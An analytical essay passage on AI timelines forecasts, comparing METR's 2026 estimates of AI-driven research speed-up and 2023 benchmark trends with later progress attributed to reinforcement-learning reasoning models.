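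The estimate depends heavily on the comparison. With the 1.4 from all developers and METR's 80%, the speed-up due to AI is about 1.3 times. Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 in 2026, so that figure is hardly surprising. METR offered two explanations for the lower number. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its index suggests, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

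Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, and most gave dates in 2027. In one, they kept only the simulated futures in their model that matched the 1.7, which moved the superhuman researcher to February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later. This filtering treats the 1.7 as known, although METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3 instead of 2. When a well-considered model gives such an uncertain observation a 4% chance, that is some reason to doubt the observation. A simpler extrapolation that assumed no further acceleration still gave late 2027, and one based on employees' reports of their productivity gave mid-2028, so the forecast does not depend on the filtering alone.

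Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, doubted that the acceleration would last. Popst argued that companies were expanding expensive new methods from a very small base, which brings fast gains until the methods become a large part of the budget. Popst also argued that the index had sped up at least 18 months before AI began to help researchers with coding, so something else must have started the acceleration. METR partly agrees, attributing some of the late 2025 acceleration to other factors. The published evidence can't settle whether AI has since become the main cause.

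Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that people should not have been surprised. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5. In his view, anyone who needed a major revision in November was right to make it but had made a mistake before. Yudkowsky made the same complaint about Metaculus users in 2022, but it has more force here because Anthropic's estimate was public and specific.

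### Old trends and new methods

If AI has progressed faster than the 2023 forecasts predicted, forecasters may have misread the evidence they had, or there may have been later developments that this evidence did not indicate. We can partly distinguish between these explanations by extending the trends of 2023 and measuring how far AI progress exceeded them.

When OpenAI released GPT-4, the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index stood at about 120.5 and was rising by 8.3 points a year. At that rate, it would have reached about 140 by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, scored 150, about 14 months ahead of the trend. METR's time horizons show a similar lead. If they had doubled every seven months from GPT-4's 5.4 minutes, they would have reached just under three hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month was 12 hours, about 15 months ahead, or about six months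 ahead if the true figure was at the bottom of METR's range.

On the index, the earlier trend accounts for about two thirds of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Forecasters who were surprised by that part had underestimated the trend, though in 2023 they had only scattered benchmarks to judge it by. The remaining third came from a speed-up that began in 2024.

Epoch AI found strong evidence of that speed-up on three of the four measures it examined and attributed it to reasoning models. Developers train these with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Epoch AI dates the faster trend to early 2024, months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, that September. This is a slight problem for the explanation, but the start of a trend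 is hard to date from a few models, and a run of strong results late in the year could make the estimated date too early.

Progress may have kept up with the 2023 trend only because of reinforcement learning. Greenblatt thought that GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better pretrained model than its predecessors, and that OpenAI was getting more from reinforcement learning than from further pretraining. Without reinforcement learning, the believers in scaling might have looked too optimistic. They were roughly right about the pace of progress, but partly for a different reason from the one they gave.

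Forecasters in 2023 could have known that a better method might come along, though not that it would be reinforcement learning. Better methods had already produced the jump in MATH scores that surprised forecasters in 2022. Allowing for another such improvement would have justified assigning more probability to early AGI dates, but not being confident in them.

If METR is right, the speed-up it reported in 2026 has yet another cause, which is AI's help with AI research. Cotra and Davidson had both allowed for this by January 2023, with little evidence from working systems. Forecasters who simply extended the benchmark trends of 2023 left it out.
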